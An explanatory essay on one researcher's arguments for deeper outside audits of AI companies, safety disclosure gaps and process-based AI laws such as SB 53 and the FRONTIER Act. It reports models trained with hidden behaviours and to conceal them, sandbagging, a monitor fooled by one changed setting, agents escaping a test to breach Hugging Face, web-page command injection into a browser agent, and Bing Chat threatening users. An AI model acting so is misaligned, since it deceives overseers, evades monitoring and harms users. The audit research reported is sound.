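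*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Casper and another group of co-authors (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), proposed that evaluators should also wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

The comparison with employees is a good answer to worries about disloyal auditors. It answers worries about hackers less well, because each remote connection gives them another way in. Evaluators can avoid that risk by working on the premises, using company computers under supervision. The practical burden is harder to dismiss. Standard contracts and a single contact person would save some staff time, but a longer evaluation can still delay a launch, and few organisations are qualified to do the work.

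Developers may also fear what auditors will find. In the September paper, Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept this, since audits are partly meant to expose problems. They recognise that voluntary assessments put cooperative companies at a disadvantage, because a company that refuses has no findings to disclose. This is one argument for requiring audits by law.

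### Do auditors with deeper access find more?

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, and pointed out that it carries less risk and shows how a system would behave in use. They left open when auditors need more access. Two 2026 studies, neither with Casper as an author, partly measured when they do.

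In November, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's depth of access to a model, number of queries and size.

The researchers built 1,650 small models, and one task was to estimate how differently each model treated two groups of people. More queries cut the average error (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because unequal treatment is a property of a model's outputs.

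Another task, on 1,500 small models, was to catch a developer that answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored probes by how often they ranked a dishonest response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes with access only to the model's final prediction scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries they had. Deeper access raised the average score by a total of about 0.19. This result helps Casper's case the most, because he worries that the company under audit may not be honest.

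The last task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. Access to the internal layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the average score, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, however, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie more access made the probes worse.

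So a little access can help a lot, and much more access may add almost nothing. But the probes only read a model's internal activity. The study did not test fine-tuning the model or examining its training data, the methods that would have helped the virus auditor. The first two tasks also used tiny models that are very different from frontier systems.

The other study is less favourable to Casper. In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 versions of an open-weight language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

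With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best configurations succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs, and all of them combined black-box tools with a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts. The same tools without the second model did no better than chat. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with tougher training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

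White-box access evidently does not guarantee a better audit. The result was partly due to the investigator, a small model that often failed to use its tools or followed false leads, and skilled people might do better. The best-performing black-box tools also required more access than an ordinary chat window provides, because they involved writing the start of the model's reply or making it continue raw text outside the chat format. Fine-tuning was again not among the tools.

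Tests with human investigators have favoured deeper access. Goyal and colleagues point out that the one team that failed in Anthropic's 2025 audit of a deliberately flawed model had only black-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Casper (2025) had dismissed sandbagging research in an August 2025 post on Bluesky as "a confusing reframing of fairly well studied and previously solved problems". But sandbagging is close to the virus auditor's problem, and the exercise supports his case for deeper access.

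### Evaluators inside the companies

On 30 September 2025 Casper wrote on Bluesky that it was "cool to see" AI companies starting to report tests that used fine-tuning or interpretability. The companies ran these tests themselves, so outsiders still had to take the results on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reviewed the state of outside assessment in December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as the public. Casper is one of the paper's dozens of authors, though it states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

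Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. The first matches the best existing practice. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors would see more of a company's confidential information, rely less on what it tells them and examine it as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

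METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in March that one of its researchers had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, though none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. In one case, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Prompting the model would not have revealed it, so it is a better argument for outside-the-box access than anything in the 2024 paper.

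A second visit, to OpenAI that summer, showed how a company can limit an investigation. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI had planned for only two days but, to its credit, twice invited the team back to fill gaps in the data. Even so, the incident was so large that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, as Charnock and colleagues note in the September paper.

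The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. In their September proposal, Charnock and colleagues recommend that these evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would start by examining how the company monitors and restricts its internal agents, and the alignment of its models. The company could remove sensitive details from a report, but could not remove findings just because they were unwelcome.

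This goes well beyond what Casper asked for in 2024, and it fits his view that the danger lies in institutions as much as in models. It would also concentrate scrutiny in a few organisations that depend on a company's goodwill for access. To reassure developers, the authors mention a clause that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish, which it would be most tempted to do when the findings were bad.

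## What does he find missing from companies' disclosures, and what rules does he want?

Outside evaluations can inform the public only if someone publishes the results. Casper and his co-authors have measured how much developers publish about safety and found large gaps, though the best-known companies often disclose more than the rest.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as browsing the web or editing files, with little supervision. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) lists 67 agents that were available at the end of 2024. The researchers filled in 33 fields about each agent from public sources and asked the developers for corrections, and 36% of the developers replied. Developers had released documentation for 70% of the agents and code for 49%, but the researchers found a public safety policy for only 19.4%, information about internal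 safety tests for 7.5%, and information about tests by outsiders for 9%.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied fewer agents in more depth. Casper was one of the two senior authors. From 95 candidates, they chose 30 general-purpose agents that were popular or came from prominent or valuable companies. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, and a second person checked every entry. They found no information for 17% of all entries, but for 56% of those in the eight safety fields (135 of 240). Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

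Most of these agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The model's developer may have published a long evaluation report, but that report does not cover what happens when another company gives the model a browser and permission to act. Only four agents had their own system card. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, although it had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the index. In 2025, security researchers showed that malicious web pages could slip commands to it. Staufer and colleagues call the general pattern a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad principles but release evidence selectively.

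The share of agents with published internal safety results rose from 7.5% in the first edition to 17% in the second. This doesn't show that developers became more open, because the first edition included 18 academic projects and the second selected for popularity and size. A blank field means only that the researchers found nothing public. They asked every company for corrections, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

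OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported the most. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one. The index is therefore stronger evidence against the wider industry than against the frontier developers Casper criticises most often.

### Open-weight models

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a paper from November 2025 in its first version, did a similar exercise for models that anyone can download. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a language model in 2025, and read the documentation of each one's most popular model. They looked for five safeguards:

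- filtering harmful material out of the training data;
- training the model to resist tampering;
- testing what the model does after someone tampers with it;
- releasing the model in stages;
- tracing copies and modified versions after release.

Six of the ten developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for its gpt-oss models. None of the ten mentioned any of the other three safeguards. Among the image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes, only the developers of FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned filtering data for safety.

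Tampering tests matter more for open-weight models because a developer cannot recall them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month.

Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and that some of the methods may still be too immature to use. Even the best models trained to resist tampering lose that resistance after outsiders subject them to several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. It is hard to blame a company for not reporting a safeguard that barely works, but the lack of tampering tests is less excusable because OpenAI has shown that a developer can run and publish them.

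Thin documentation also slows research. Several teams found that filtering the training data greatly reduced what a model knew about dangerous biology, but a study of gpt-oss found filtering ineffective. The reason for the difference is hard to establish because developers often don't report how much data they removed. In November 2025, Casper complained that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had released its open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking with no safety reporting at all.

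### How people use the models

Companies also decide what the public learns about how people use their products. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that Anka Reuel, who runs the Harvard lab with Casper, objects that no independent source can corroborate the companies' usage reports. She and Shayne Longpre, a co-author of the open-weight paper, led the AI Observatory, a project to provide such a source. It combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, all collected with the users' consent.

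Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) replies that public datasets overrepresent casual use. That spring, the company had let three outside groups study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations using their own research questions. It could remove confidential information from their results but had no right to suppress findings it disliked. The researchers saw only totals for categories that Claude had assigned, so, unlike with public datasets, they could not read a conversation to check whether Claude had classified it correctly.

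### Why he distrusts evaluation reports but wants more of them

Casper also wrote in November 2025 that evaluation reports are too easy to game and probably lack construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite a study that found many tests of harmlessness track a model's general ability more than anything else. A developer could raise its score on such a test just by building a more capable model. As an example of gaming, Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) mentions reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking and released a different version.

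Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in June 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually failed to explain why their test results implied that their models were safe. The models often scored well on tests of dangerous skills, but the companies still concluded that the risk was acceptable.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied the frameworks in which companies set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. Companies left out 30% of the significant changes, or 64% counting those they mentioned too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed or in which direction. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to announce these clearly than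 changes that strengthened one.

An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Practice also varies a lot between companies. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison showing every change for most of its recent revisions, whereas xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

Casper wants the law to require more of these reports, even though they are unreliable evidence that a model is safe, because they can still be good evidence of what the company knew if someone later sues. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Companies could not follow that advice if the law required them to document risks. The public and the courts could then compare developers' precautions,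 and a company that had skipped a standard test would have to explain why.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not fix the tests. If a test measures the wrong thing, a court that compares two companies' scores will learn little about which one was careful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem with a blueprint for federal rules, whose evaluations, comparable reports and audits depend on methods "that do not yet exist". The reports Casper wants would be most useful for plain facts, such as whether a test was run, who ran it and what the company did about the result.

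Companies could answer Stein-Perlman's complaint more easily if they published safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case, a company has to state the reasoning that evaluation reports tend to leave out. The company still writes the argument and chooses the tests behind it, so outsiders would need to see the full case, and ideally the test data, to judge whether the argument holds.

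### Evidence and delay

Many politicians and researchers have called for "evidence-based AI policy", usually meaning that governments should not impose heavy rules without strong evidence of harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this argument in 2024 when he vetoed an AI safety bill. In *Pitfalls*, Casper and his co-authors agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the existing evidence is biased and that waiting for more can make it harder to get.

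One bias comes from what companies choose to reveal. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft patched the product but never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind the failure, so other developers could not learn from it. Another bias comes from what is easy to measure. Researchers can easily train a model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words often remains. A third comes from relying on a good record, as engineers did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

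Industry money also influences what researchers study. Hiscott cites a 2020 study that found 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken funding from them.

Casper and colleagues cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as a precedent, because both funded doubtful research and kept asking for more evidence. They print three quotations with the subjects blacked out and ask readers to guess the source of each. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed the California bill.

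The exercise is clever but proves little, since a call for more evidence can be a stalling tactic in one debate and sensible in another. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI executives warn loudly about theirs. Hiscott acknowledges this difference and suggests that companies may use the warnings to present themselves as the only people able to solve the problem. But if both denials and warnings count as signs of manipulation, the case against the companies needs other evidence.

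*Pitfalls* points out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a prominent 2024 article, did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI or technology companies. Still, the two sides are closer than the tobacco comparison implies. The article also called for incident reporting and a registry, though it did not say what regulators should do, and its first author, Rishi Bommasani, later co-wrote the open-weight paper with Casper.

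### The rules he proposes

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, for example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

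They propose fifteen such measures, and compared them with the laws and plans of six countries and the European Union in February 2025.

| Measure | In place | Partly in place, or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute for AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | Brazil; China (proposed) |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | US (proposed) |
| Document intended uses and basic facts | EU | Brazil, China, South Korea; Canada (proposed) |
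| Internal risk assessments | Brazil, EU, South Korea | China; Canada (proposed) |
| Independent risk assessments | None | China, EU, South Korea |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | Brazil, China, South Korea |
| Monitoring reports after release | EU | None |
| Document security measures | EU | China |
| Document computing power, with its providers and location | None | EU; US (proposed) |
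| Document shutdown procedures | Brazil | EU; Canada (proposed) |
| Give documents to regulators in full and to the public with redactions | None | China, EU, South Korea; Canada (proposed) |
| Let courts compare a company's documents with its competitors' | None | None |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | None |
| Incident reporting | Brazil, EU | None |

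The EU had nine of the measures in full and five in part, while Britain and the United States each had only a government institute. The table counts written rules and doesn't measure enforcement. It also treats Brazil's bill as enacted, although only the Senate had passed it by then. No jurisdiction had fully put in place the two measures that Casper's argument depends on most, independent assessments and comparison in court.

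### Could weak evidence justify bad rules?

A sceptic could object that evidence too poor to justify a ban may also be too poor to justify an expensive reporting system. Casper and his co-authors reply that process rules are usually much cheaper, and that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what they propose. Their example is a duty to register large models, which they say would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. But this example does not show that the whole package is cheap, because registration is about the cheapest of their proposals. Independent risk assessments can take weeks of staff time and delay a launch.

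Another worry is capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. If the leading developers already do most of this work, new requirements will cost them little and their smaller competitors a lot. Some proposed laws would spare most small firms because they apply only to systems whose development exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing power. Casper and his co-authors concede that cost and computing power are crude measures of risk, but defend them as the best available until governments can evaluate models themselves.

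The paper also addresses the fear that reporting rules will lead to harsher ones. It answers that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. That is a good reply in principle, but developers still have some reason for suspicion, because Casper also wants liability and taxes heavy enough to slow AI development. Transparency would help him argue for those measures, though it could also weaken his case if the reports showed that companies were managing the risks well.

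### Disclosure and audit law in the United States

In September 2025 Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Casper praised. It is largely a process law of the kind he had proposed. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. Zhu points out that a justification can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed. He wants the law to require a full list, which would be an easy way to stop companies from quietly dropping commitments.

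The law's incident reporting requirement is also narrow. According to Goyal and colleagues, it did not require OpenAI to report the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by its agents, because reportable incidents mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. New York has passed a similar transparency law. Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature passed in 2026, differs from the other two mainly in its independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

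A federal bill would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties, each added to the one before:

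1. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
2. Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo an annual independent audit. They must publish the audit report, with redactions.
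3. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a government-licensed verifier, who can see unredacted records at any time and judges whether the company's precautions are adequate.

Under the bill, violations could cost up to $1 million a day. "Loss of control" would become a reportable incident, a category that might have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill would also require a federal watchdog to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry, which would partly address the worry about capture.

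The bill covers much of Casper's list, including registration, independent assessment and incident reporting, but it leaves other gaps. A developer that uses less computing power would have no duties, even if it gave away the weights of a very capable model. The annual audit checks whether a company complies with its own framework, so a company could make the audit easier to pass by weakening the framework. Federal minimum requirements would limit this, but officials haven't written them yet.

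According to its summary, the bill would require companies to publish the annual audit, but the summary doesn't mention any duty to publish the verifier's assessments, which would draw on much better access. The bill would also stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, so California could not strengthen the federal rules if they turned out to be weak.
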